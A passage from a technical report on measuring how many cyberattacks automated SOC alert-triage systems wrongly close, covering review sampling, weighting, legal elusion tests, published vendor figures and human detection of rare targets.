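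Delays also distort trends. If most missed attacks take six months to surface, most of last month's are not yet on record, so a system that is getting worse can seem to be improving.

Late discoveries are also a biased sample of the attacks the system missed. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some bank customers rarely check their statements, so fraud against them is less likely to get a correct label. Similarly, the intruder's aim affects which network attacks are discovered. Victims notice ransomware because it locks their files and demands payment, while someone stealing data tries to stay unnoticed.

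Suppose the 20 attacks missed in the opening example were 12 ransomware attacks and 8 data thefts, and that 9 of the ransomware attacks and 1 of the thefts were later discovered. Ransomware makes up 60% of the missed attacks but 90% of those discovered. Retraining on the discovered attacks would mostly teach the ranker to recognise attacks that get discovered anyway.

The discoveries are still valuable because they show the recorded false-negative rate of 0% is wrong. With 10 known misses among 190 known attacks, the rate is at least 5.3%. But the discoveries do not set an upper limit. If another 10 attacks remain hidden, as in this example, the rate is 10%, and if another 100 do, it is 38%.

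## Sampling closed alerts for human review

To put an upper bound on the number of attacks a system has missed, people have to read closed alerts that nothing has flagged. The alerts they select for this are called a review sample.

A team may review a sample of closed alerts to estimate how many attacks the system missed, or to find those attacks while the team can still respond. A sample that works well for one purpose can work badly for the other, because every closed alert must have a known chance of selection for an estimate, while analysts looking for attacks should read the alerts most likely to come from one.

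### Reading closed alerts at random

Suppose that a system closes 50,000 alerts in a month and that 5 of them come from attacks, one alert for each attack. Analysts read 500 of the closed alerts, chosen at random. Each attack alert has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

For a 95% chance, the team would have to read a share f of the alerts such that (1 − f)⁵ = 0.05. That share is 45%, or about 22,500 alerts. At the earlier rate of 12 an hour, reading them would take 1,875 hours, compared with 42 hours for the sample of 500. A common shortcut gives 30,000 alerts because it treats the draws as independent, as if the same alert could be drawn twice. The shortcut works well only when the sample is a small part of the whole.

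The sample also gives a poor estimate of how many attacks are among the closed alerts each month. Analysts read one alert in 100, so each attack they find counts as 100, and the estimate is always a multiple of 100. If the true number is 5 a month, the estimates would average 5 over many months, but about 95% of them would be 0 and nearly all the rest 100.

#### What an empty sample proves

A sample with no attacks in it still sets an upper limit. If a share q of the closed alerts came from attacks, the chance that n random alerts would include none is about (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the limit:

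(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check a random sample of 500 from 50,000 closed alerts and find no attacks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the attack rate of about 3 / 500, or 0.6%. That is 300 of the 50,000 alerts. If there were more than 300 attack alerts, reviewers would have found at least one in a sample of this size over 95% of the time.

Because attacks are so rare, a 0.6% limit on their share of closed alerts does little to narrow the false-negative rate. Suppose that analysts found 95 attack alerts among those the system escalated, and that the system wrongly closed another 5. The true false-negative rate is then 5 / 100, or 5%. Finding no attacks in the sample shows only that the system probably closed fewer than 300, which puts the rate below 300 / 395, or 76%. Even a system that met the 2% target reported by Ndichu and colleagues would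 be hard to certify. With 95 known attack alerts, two missed ones would put the rate above 2%, so the team would have to rule out two or more. That would require reading about 38,800 of the 50,000 closed alerts and finding no attacks.

Samples can be combined across months. A team that reads 500 alerts a month for a year without finding an attack has read 6,000, which lowers the limit to 0.05%, or an average of 25 alerts a month. But this limit applies to the year as a whole. If attackers adopted a new technique in December, only December's 500 alerts could have revealed it.

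### Reading more of the unfamiliar alerts

Analysts are more likely to find missed attacks if they review more of the closed alerts where they expect them. Stratified sampling divides the closed alerts into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. One way to form the groups is by out-of-distribution score.

Suppose the score identifies 1,000 of the 50,000 closed alerts as fairly unfamiliar, though not enough to trigger deferral, and 4 of the 5 attack alerts are among them. The team still reads 500 alerts in total, 400 from these and 100 from the other 49,000, but the chance of finding at least one of the four is now 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

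This improvement depends on where the attacks are, which the team doesn't know in advance:

| Location of the 5 attack alerts | Chance of finding one: 500 at random | Chance of finding one: 400 unfamiliar and 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unfamiliar, 1 among the others | 4.9% | 87% |
| Spread at random over all 50,000 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| All among the others | 4.9% | 1.0% |

If the score is uninformative, the stratified sample does no worse than the random one. It does worse only if attacks tend to look familiar, for example when an intruder logs in with stolen credentials at normal hours.

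The stratified sample also gives a weaker upper limit on missed attacks when reviewers find none. By the rule of three, if 100 sampled familiar alerts contain no attacks, the upper limit for all 49,000 is 3%, or 1,470 attacks. The random sample of the same total size gave a limit of 300.

### Weighting the attacks found

Because the team reads a much larger share of one group than of the other, it can't simply multiply its finds by 100. Instead, it can use the kind of weighting described earlier for training data, known as inverse-probability weighting:

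estimated number missed = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the attack alerts found

An unfamiliar alert had a 400 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, so each find in that group counts as 2.5 finds. An alert from the other group had a 100 in 49,000 chance, so each find there counts as 490.

In a typical month, the analysts might find two attack alerts in the unfamiliar group and none in the other. The estimate is then 2 × 2.5 = 5, which happens to be correct. If the 100 familiar alerts also included the fifth attack alert, the estimate would be 5 + 490 = 495. This would happen in only one month in 490, and the method is correct on average because that high estimate offsets the other 489 months, when the fifth alert is missed.

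Those rare jumps account for almost all of the uncertainty. The estimate's typical distance from the truth (its standard error) is about 22 for both the stratified and the random sample. Concentrating the sample on unfamiliar alerts therefore raised the chance of finding an attack from 5% to 87% without making the estimate more precise.

With the attacks placed as in this example, the estimate is most precise when the team samples about 110 unfamiliar alerts and 390 others. This split lowers the standard error to 12.5, but it also lowers the chance of finding an attack to 38%. The standard error is still two and a half times the number of attacks the team is trying to count.

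When a sampled attack has a weight of 490, reporting the groups separately is more informative than discarding the find as a fluke. Discarding every such find would leave all familiar-looking attacks out of the estimate. One attack in a sample of 100 familiar alerts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from about 12 to 2,700 attack alerts in that group, so it is sensible to read more alerts from the group. The team should also search all the closed alerts for others like the one it found. Attacks found by that search count once each, without a weight, because the analysts did not select those alerts at random.

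Software can also choose the sample as reviewing proceeds. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method for data in which as few as one item in a million is positive. It starts from a model's estimate of how likely each item is to be positive, then uses each new label to adjust which items people read next. The method aims for the most precise estimate from a fixed number of labels, and Marchant reports smaller errors than earlier methods. For closed alerts, the starting model matters a great deal. If the ranker that closed the alerts also supplies the probabilities, a new attack that it scored near zero may have a tiny chance of selection and, if someone does read it, an enormous weight in the estimate.

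#### Attacks with many alerts

These examples assume one alert per attack, but some attacks produce many more, and random sampling of alerts mostly finds those. The break-in at the supercomputing center produced about 1,100 alerts from one server. If a system had closed all of them, and they were among 50,000 closed alerts, a random sample of 500 would have included about 11, and the chance of missing every one would have been about 1 in 63,000. The same sample would miss an attack with a single alert 99% of the time.

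To estimate the number of attacks instead of attack alerts, the team has to weight each attack it finds by the inverse of the chance that the sample would include at least one of its alerts. At a 1% sampling rate, an attack with ten alerts has a 9.6% chance of discovery, so it counts as 10.5 attacks if found. Alternatively, the team can group each machine's alerts by day and sample groups instead of alerts. An analyst then sees a whole episode, and a noisy machine is no more likely to be chosen than a quiet one.

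### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers in US lawsuits have a similar problem. Each side must give the other its relevant documents, which may be a few hundred emails among several hundred thousand. Lawyers use keyword searches or learned models to select documents for review, and nobody reads most of the rest. To check what the selection missed, they run an elusion test, in which they review a random sample of the documents left out (the null set or discard pile). The share of the sample that proves relevant is the elusion rate, which corresponds to the false omission rate in triage.

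In *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, says elusion tests are supplementing or replacing older methods. One reason is that measuring recall directly takes a very large random sample when relevant documents are rare.

#### A test that missed 28 documents

*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case, shows how to interpret such a test and how easily people can misread one. Its author, Philip Favro, was the special master the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence. Deal Genius searched its emails, handed over 54 documents and then read a random sample of 2,397 from a null set of 590,706. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

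The order gives 2% as an example of a benchmark below which parties may agree to stop searching, and 0.08% is far below it. But by then the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, and Favro calculated that about 530 of them would be relevant. That is nearly ten times the 54 documents in the latest production, although Deal Genius had produced more than 2,000 others in earlier rounds. The estimate is very uncertain, because two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 are consistent with anything from about 70 to 2,000 in the whole null set.

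O2COOL then proposed a keyword search that combined terms for the product with two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro thought this raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test. But the sample covered only about one document in 246, and a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against the test.

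His stronger criticism is that Deal Genius had collected the entire mailboxes of two people instead of only the relevant four years, so the null set contained an unknown but possibly very large number of emails that could not have mattered. These emails lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed. Similarly, if a noisy new rule in a SOC adds 50,000 benign alerts to the 50,000 that the system already closes, the false omission rate halves, but the system still misses 5 attacks.

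Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a second keyword search, which had found 18 more documents, or 50 including attachments and related messages. When a SOC learns of a new attack, it can similarly search its closed alerts for the attacker's addresses or files. A targeted search can find attacks that a random sample small enough to review would almost certainly miss, but only if somebody knows what to look for.

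#### Sample sizes and recall

Lawyers often describe a sample by its margin of error, such as "±2% at 95% confidence". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that this just means a random sample of about 2,400 documents, and gives 385 as the equivalent for ±5%. These sizes assume the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. A ±2% margin is uninformative for rare attacks, since 2% of 50,000 closed alerts is 1,000. The rule of three is more useful. If a random sample of 2,400 alerts contains no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate is about 3/2,400, or 0.125%, which is about 63 of the 50,000 alerts.

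An elusion test also checks only the discard pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that relying on it alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes document-review software that can sample from either the discard pile or the whole project. In triage, the broader sample would include alerts that the system escalated and an analyst then dismissed, some of which may also be missed attacks.

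Larger samples can lower the total cost of a review. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, studied reviews in which a model keeps suggesting documents until the lawyers have found a target share of the relevant ones. Lawyers who are unsure how much they have found tend to continue well past the target. Spending more on sampling let them stop sooner, which lowered the total cost in almost all scenarios. Similarly, a SOC that doesn't know its miss rate might set a cautious threshold and escalate thousands of harmless alerts. However, a lawsuit usually has a more or less fixed collection of documents, while a SOC's alerts change, so a sample that justifies a threshold now may not justify it a few months later.

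### How Sophos samples AACT's closures

AACT, the Sophos triage system, is one of the few published systems that close alerts on live networks and have people check a sample of the closed alerts.

AACT assigns each incoming alert to a category based on the rule that fired or, for alerts from other companies' products, their title with names removed. Many of AACT's 29 features concern the history of that category. Others concern the users, machines and programs named in the alert, such as the highest rate at which analysts recently investigated alerts about any one of them. The rest include the share of the past day's alerts that analysts have resolved and the number of users and machines the alert names.

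AACT uses gradient boosting, a kind of model that typically combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model estimates the probability that an analyst would add an alert to an investigation. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise, it places the alert in the queue with a score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for that score. The rates update within five minutes of an analyst acting on an alert. If an analyst marks an alert about a user's account as malicious, the next alert about that account can score higher without retraining.

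#### Results before and after deployment

Turcotte and colleagues first tested AACT on past alerts, always training on earlier data and testing on later data. With a suitable threshold, it removed 34% of alerts from the queue with a false-negative rate of 1.5%. They add that the reduction would be about 74% if it included 728,834 alerts that AACT had already closed in live use. The false-negative rate does not cover those alerts, because the test excluded them.

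Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, roughly 1.9 million. The false-negative rate was 1.36%, which Turcotte and colleagues describe as less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

Analysts investigated 13.5% of the alerts in the original six-month dataset. If the same share applied to the 3.1 million alerts, a false-negative rate of 1.36% would mean, as a rough estimate, that AACT wrongly closed about 5,800 alerts, or around 220 a week across all customers. That is 0.3% of the closed alerts, 30 times the share in the earlier example with 5 attacks in 50,000.

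This higher share makes the miss rate much easier to measure. A simple random sample of 10,000 closed alerts would contain about 30 misses, enough to estimate that the false-negative rate is between roughly 0.9% and 1.9%. But a miss here is an alert that an analyst would have investigated, and many of those may not come from successful attacks. Sampling can therefore measure AACT's agreement with analysts fairly well but still provide little information about the rarest and most serious attacks.

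#### Equal shares for every category

Sophos measures the false-negative rate by sending analysts some of the alerts that AACT would otherwise close. An analyst who recognises an attack can respond at once, which would not be possible if the closed alerts were read weeks later. The analysts' decisions also become training data, whereas the alerts that AACT closes do not.

Sophos uses disproportionate stratified sampling, with each alert category making up an equal share of the sample regardless of how many alerts it produces. Turcotte and colleagues do not say whether or how they weighted the sample back to the true proportions. They also give no sample size or margin of error for the 1.36%.

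The weighting could matter a great deal. Suppose that AACT closes 100,000 alerts in a common category and 1,000 in a rare one, and that analysts read 100 from each. They find six misses in total:

| Misses found | Estimate with weights | Estimate without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 common, 5 rare | 1 × 1,000 + 5 × 10 = 1,050 | 6 / 200 × 101,000 = 3,030 |
| 5 common, 1 rare | 5 × 1,000 + 1 × 10 = 5,010 | 6 / 200 × 101,000 = 3,030 |

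Without weights, the same sample could make the system's miss rate look almost three times as high as it is, or two-fifths lower. The published rate may well be correctly weighted, but readers cannot check that.

Equal shares are good for finding new types of alert. If a newly installed product raises 20 alerts in a category of its own and AACT would close them all, a sample of up to 100 per category would include every one. Equal shares are much less useful when a new attack sets off an old rule. If 20 alerts from new malware fall into a category with 100,000 closed alerts, a sample of 100 has only a 2% chance of including any of them. The malware in the earlier logging example would be hidden this way. Subdividing large categories by out-of-distribution score could help if the malware's alerts differed from the rest in features the score uses.

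#### The two missed incidents

Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, the security event behind a wrongly closed alert also produced another alert that AACT correctly escalated. The other two incidents were discovered later, and the researchers traced both to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

AACT is sensitive to such mistakes because its most important features are recent analyst decisions. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert about a stolen account, the investigation rate for that account can fall, which makes AACT more likely to close the next alert about it. Customers report most labelling errors, so the labels are usually correct by the time engineers retrain the model, but the errors may already have made the live scores less accurate. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions by experienced analysts, or to decisions that several analysts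 agree on.

The count of two includes only the incidents that people discovered, so it does not estimate how many AACT missed in total. If reviewers found either one in the sample, it would represent further incidents among the alerts that nobody read. If customers reported them, the count has the same bias as other late discoveries.

### Intezer's figures for low-severity alerts

Instead of sampling, a team could have software investigate every alert. Intezer sells such a system, and it analysed more than 25 million customer alerts in 2025 (Williams, 2026, *Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches*). Analysing every alert eliminates sampling error, but the published results still vary greatly with the choice of denominator.

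*Alert fatigue is costing you*, Intezer's own summary, reports as its main finding that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational (Schonberg, 2026). This is a share of confirmed incidents, so it implies that about 99% of them began with a more severe alert. It does not mean that 1% of low-severity alerts are real.

Schonberg adds that an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year would have about 50 such threats that nobody investigates. BetaNews' *Ignoring low-severity alerts risks opening the door to real threats* repeats the estimate. A May 2026 article in The Hacker News, a security news site, explains it as 1% of 450,000 alerts, "roughly 54 real threats annually". But 1% of 450,000 is 4,500, while 54 would be 1% of 5,400 confirmed incidents.

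A June article by a commercial partner in The Hacker News (2026) gives the missing steps. It assumes that 60% of alerts go uninvestigated, that 2% of those are real incidents and that 1% of those incidents began as low-severity alerts:

450,000 × 0.60 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 54

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions fit together badly. They imply 5,400 real incidents a year among alerts that nobody investigated, of which 5,346 began at higher severity. Those would be a far larger problem than the 54 low-severity incidents, and they conflict with the article's claim that teams investigate severe alerts. The 1% is the low-severity share of all confirmed incidents, and that share should be higher among uninvestigated alerts if teams mostly skip low-severity ones. The article gives no source for the 2%. Without the 60% step, the same method gives 90 low-severity incidents, some of which a team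 might have investigated.

Schonberg's figures for endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines) raise another problem. In one passage, the share of incidents that began as low-severity alerts rises to nearly 2% on endpoints. In another, 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents. These are different quantities, and both figures can be true only if endpoints had about as many low-severity alerts as confirmed incidents, which is hard to reconcile with a huge unread backlog. The two passages may be describing the same figure in different ways.

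The difference matters to any team deciding what to review. Suppose that 200,000 of an organisation's 450,000 alerts are low-severity endpoint alerts. If 1.9% of them are real, that is 3,800 incidents, and a random sample of 500 alerts would contain about 10. If only 54 are real, the same sample would contain none about 87% of the time. Neither Schonberg nor the download page for the original report, Intezer's *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026), gives the counts of low-severity alerts and confirmed incidents needed to tell which case applies.

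The labels are uncertain too, because Intezer's own system produced most of them. The company reports that its verdicts are 98% accurate and that fewer than 2% of alerts go to a person. At that accuracy, 450,000 alerts a year would produce 9,000 wrong verdicts. If even 1% of those verdicts marked harmless low-severity alerts as real threats, there would be 90 such errors, more than the 54 threats.

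## How well analysts find rare attacks among low-ranked alerts

The estimates in the previous section assume that reviewers recognise every attack they read, but some will call an alert from a real attack harmless. Analysts have helpful information that a ranker lacks, but people tend to miss things they seldom see, and attacks are very rare among closed alerts.

### What a person can add

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs, about how they judge alerts. Interviewees stressed that analysts need to know the organisation. One SOC saw far more ICMP traffic than usual (network devices use ICMP for error messages and connection tests), and the networking team, who sat beside the analysts, couldn't explain it. The cause was a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. Another SOC had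 a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. Because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database.

A ranker cannot use a furniture catalogue or a conversation across the office unless engineers turn them into features. Analysts can also ask for new evidence. One interviewee described asking customers whether they had changed a server that had gone quiet, which sometimes prompted the customers to check.

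In most of these examples, the extra knowledge explained a harmless alert. It can also expose an attack, such as when an employee denies having logged in, but the interviewees gave no figures for how often that happens. In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that analysts can detect anomalies that automated systems miss, and one disagreed. This is weak evidence because the practitioners were rating their own usefulness. The "99%" in the title is one interviewee's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of those false positives to benign triggers.

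Not every analyst has this knowledge. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks see only the logs their customers share, and some lack the security clearance to look at a customer's network diagrams. Incentives also matter. Interviewees at these monitoring companies said they were under pressure to report anything suspicious, partly for fear of fines, whereas some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close.

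### Twelve analysts and six real cases

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how accurately analysts judge real alerts. In April 2025, 12 analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe each had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own network. They used their normal tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why.

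| Case | Label | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted developer traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

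The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). On the two true alarms, they were right in 19 of 24 (79%). In the other five, they gave four wrong verdicts and left one case unanswered.

These figures depend on the label for the Windows case. In a footnote, Moosmann and colleagues call the case a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. If they are right, the analysts made 54 correct decisions (75%) and recognised true alarms only 22 times out of 36 (61%).

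Fewer than four in ten correct verdicts came with a valid explanation. Some analysts only repeated the alert's name or copied the tool's output. Many said they lacked information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the list of the company's machines. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations.

Closed alerts would probably be harder to review than these cases. Security tools had already blocked the two attacks and labelled them as malicious, so an analyst could get the right answer by trusting the tool. With low-ranked alerts, an analyst who trusts the tool will get every missed attack wrong. The share of true alarms, at least a third of the cases, was also far higher than in any sample of closed alerts. The pace was realistic, however, since six cases in 30 minutes is 12 an hour, the rate used in the earlier examples.

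The study is small, but comparable evidence is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies in their survey had evidence from live operations.

### Rare targets in visual search

Most research on how rarity affects detection comes from visual search, in which people look at an image and decide whether it contains a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When 1% of the images did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

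Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists reading mammograms missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set that contained many cancers (HealthManagement, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*).

People can miss a rare type of target even when they regularly find more common types. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. If a similar effect occurs in a SOC, an analyst who finds port scans every day could still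 overlook a technique that appears once a year.

Researchers have proposed three causes:

- People stop searching sooner because they usually find nothing.
- They require stronger evidence before they call something a target.
- They look first at things that resemble the targets they have seen most often.

In simple tasks, some misses may also happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) gives this as the explanation in some circumstances.

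The first three causes could all apply to alert review, because an analyst has to decide when to stop looking through logs, how much evidence justifies an escalation and which log entries to read first. But someone searching an image has a few seconds and can see all of it, while an analyst has minutes and must choose what to look up. The percentages from image searches therefore don't apply to alert review, even if the effect runs in the same direction.

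### Rare attacks in email

In a closer comparison, Sawyer and Hancock (2018, *Hacking The Human*) simulated office work in which participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the attack rate, so each tenfold drop in the rate lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

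As an automatic filter removes more attacks, the person checking what gets through becomes more likely to miss those that remain, an effect Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". In triage, a better ranker leaves fewer attacks among the closed alerts, so a reviewer may find each one harder to recognise.

This experiment resembles alert review because participants judged messages rather than pictures. However, they were doing clerical work that the attacks interrupted, whereas a reviewer is looking for attacks. At the lowest attack rate, each person received only three attacks, so one person's miss rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the result depends on averages over many people.

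Attacks can be much rarer among closed alerts. In the earlier example, 5 of 50,000 closed alerts came from attacks, or 0.01%, a hundredth of the lowest rate in the email experiment. A reviewer who read 500 of these alerts at random each month would see one from an attack about once every 20 months. None of these studies tested people at such a low rate, and the logarithmic pattern may not continue that far.

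Sampling more of the unfamiliar alerts would help here too. In the same example, 4 of the 1,000 unfamiliar alerts came from attacks, so a reviewer who read 400 of them would see between one and two attacks a month on average. That rate of 0.4% is still low, but it is 40 times the average among closed alerts.

### Automation bias and the model's score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Mammography again provides some of the clearest evidence. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

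This bias is a particular problem in reviewing closed alerts, because the model was wrong about every attack the reviewer is supposed to find. A score of 0.01 beside an alert indicates that it is probably harmless, which is correct for nearly all closed alerts but misleading for the rare attack.

There is less direct evidence from SOCs. According to Ndichu and colleagues, one way analysts cope with long runs of uninformative alerts is by relying too heavily on a tool's severity scores. In the test of 12 analysts, one of the weakest performers dismissed an alert because the tool had already prevented the action.

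Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, studied how the display of a score might affect decisions, but they simulated the analysts. They trained two classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, and treated each record as an alert. They then applied three rules, each representing an analyst with a different display:

| Display | The simulated analyst escalates if |
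|---|---|
| Predicted label only | raw score ≥ 0.5 |
| Raw score, which the analyst trusts too much | raw score ≥ 0.7 |
| Calibrated score with a recommendation | calibrated score ≥ 0.09 |

They report that the second display significantly increased missed attacks. But an analyst who escalates only at 0.7 will miss every attack that one who escalates at 0.5 misses, and possibly others, so this result follows from the choice of thresholds. The study is not evidence that real analysts respond to a displayed score in this way. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose an experiment with people that would test whether they do.

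The third threshold comes from the relative costs of the two kinds of mistake:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack) = 1 / (1 + 10) = 0.09

Escalating every alert that scores above 0.09 is sensible if the probabilities are accurate and a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. An added safeguard escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, but it has no effect because the rule already escalates those alerts. The display would not help a reviewer of closed alerts either. If the system had closed everything below 0.09, every alert in the sample would come with a recommendation to close it.

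### Correcting an estimate for reviewer error

If a team knows how often its reviewers recognise an attack, it can correct the count of attacks they find:

attacks in the sample ≈ attacks found / share recognised

If reviewers recognise 70% of the attacks they read and find 7, the sample probably contained about 7 / 0.7 = 10. If it was a random sample of one closed alert in 100, the estimated number of attacks among all closed alerts rises from 700 to 1,000. In a stratified sample, the team counts each attack found as 1 divided by the product of its chance of selection and the share recognised.

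The 70% is an estimate. Suppose the team based it on a test in which reviewers recognised 14 of 20 alerts from known attacks. The true share could then plausibly be between 46% and 88%, so if reviewers found 7 attacks, the reviewed sample could contain from 8 to 15, before allowing for sampling error.

When reviewers find nothing, dividing by 0.7 still gives zero, but the upper limit changes. A reviewer who recognises 70% of attacks provides about as much information from 500 alerts as a perfect reviewer would from 350. The rule of three becomes:

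upper limit ≈ 3 / (share recognised × alerts read) = 3 / (0.7 × 500) = 0.86%

For 50,000 closed alerts, the limit rises from 300 attack alerts to about 430. Imperfect reviewers can also make some claims impossible to support. In the earlier example, a team had to rule out two or more missed attacks to certify a 2% false-negative rate. Reviewers who recognise 70% of attacks couldn't do this even by reading all 50,000 closed alerts, because they would overlook both of two attacks 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

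#### False finds

Reviewers also call some harmless alerts attacks. Suppose they read 10,000 closed alerts, of which 10 come from attacks. They recognise 7 and wrongly label 0.1% of the others, which adds 10 false finds. Dividing all 17 by 0.7 would give 24, more than twice the true number. If the team knows the false-find rate, it can correct for both errors:

attack rate = (share labelled attack − false-find rate) / (share recognised − false-find rate) = (0.0017 − 0.001) / (0.7 − 0.001) = 0.1%

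That gives the correct 10 attacks. But a small error in the false-find rate would change the answer a lot, so it is safer to have a senior analyst investigate all 17 finds and discard the false ones before making any correction.

#### Attacks that reviewers recognise less often

A single recognition rate can mislead if reviewers recognise some types of attack less often than others. Suppose a sample contains five attacks of known types, which reviewers recognise 90% of the time, and five of a new type, which they recognise 20% of the time. On average they find 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 attacks. If the team measured the recognition rate only on known types, it would estimate 5.5 / 0.9, or about 6 attacks, although there were 10. Dividing by the recognition rate therefore works least well for unfamiliar attacks, which are the main reason for reviewing closed alerts.

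### Remedies tested on other tasks

Changes to the review's design might help reviewers miss fewer attacks. Researchers have tested several, mostly on students searching images rather than analysts reading alerts.

#### Planting known targets

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Airports use threat image projection mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

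In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, 10% of which contained a T. In some sessions the researchers added 50 images with feedback after each answer. These were either spread through the session, with a T in every one, or grouped in a block, with a T in half. Both methods raised the share of real targets the students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

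A second experiment, with 160 students, tested whether this benefit extended to targets that nobody had planted. The students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was of one kind, they got better at finding that kind but not the other. When 20% of the planted targets were of a given kind, they got somewhat better at finding that kind, and the improvement grew with the percentage.

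Becker and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 32 students to find out why. Four-fifths of the planted targets were of one kind. Detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often, but they did not look at more items before giving up. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common and not from feedback alone.

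This suggests that a SOC should plant many different kinds of attack. An analyst who often sees planted port scans may get better at finding port scans but not at finding a new kind of data theft. The experiments did not show that planting one kind made people significantly worse at finding the other.

To make attacks 10% of the alerts, a team would have to add about 55 planted attacks to a monthly sample of 500, which would add less than five hours of reading a month. The results would also provide the recognition rate needed for the correction above. That rate would apply only to sessions that included planted alerts, since analysts might do worse without them. The team would have to remove the planted alerts from its count of missed attacks and from the ranker's training data.

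The 2016 study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* was less favourable, finding that inserting extra test images did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each mammogram.

#### Second readers

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second reviewer helps. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. If two reviewers each recognise 70% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will recognise 1 − 0.3² = 91%. But if they tend to miss the same attacks, the second reviewer adds little.

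Even if an analyst's mistakes on the first and second readings are independent, a second reading is often a poor use of time. Reading 1,000 random alerts once finds as many attacks on average as reading 700 perfectly, while reading 500 twice finds as many as reading 455 perfectly. A second reading makes more sense for a small group that contains most of the attacks. If the team has already read all 1,000 unfamiliar alerts in the earlier example, reading them again would find another 0.84 attacks on average. Reading 1,000 of the other 49,000 alerts, which contain one attack in total, would find 0.014.

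Two readers also make it possible to estimate the number of attacks that both missed. If each finds 7 attacks, and 5 of these are the same, the estimated total is:

7 × 7 / 5 = 9.8

The second reader found 5 of the 7 attacks the first reader found, so each reader appears to find about 70% of the attacks present. This method doesn't need planted alerts, but it underestimates the total number of attacks if both readers tend to miss the same ones.

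#### Slower decisions and other changes

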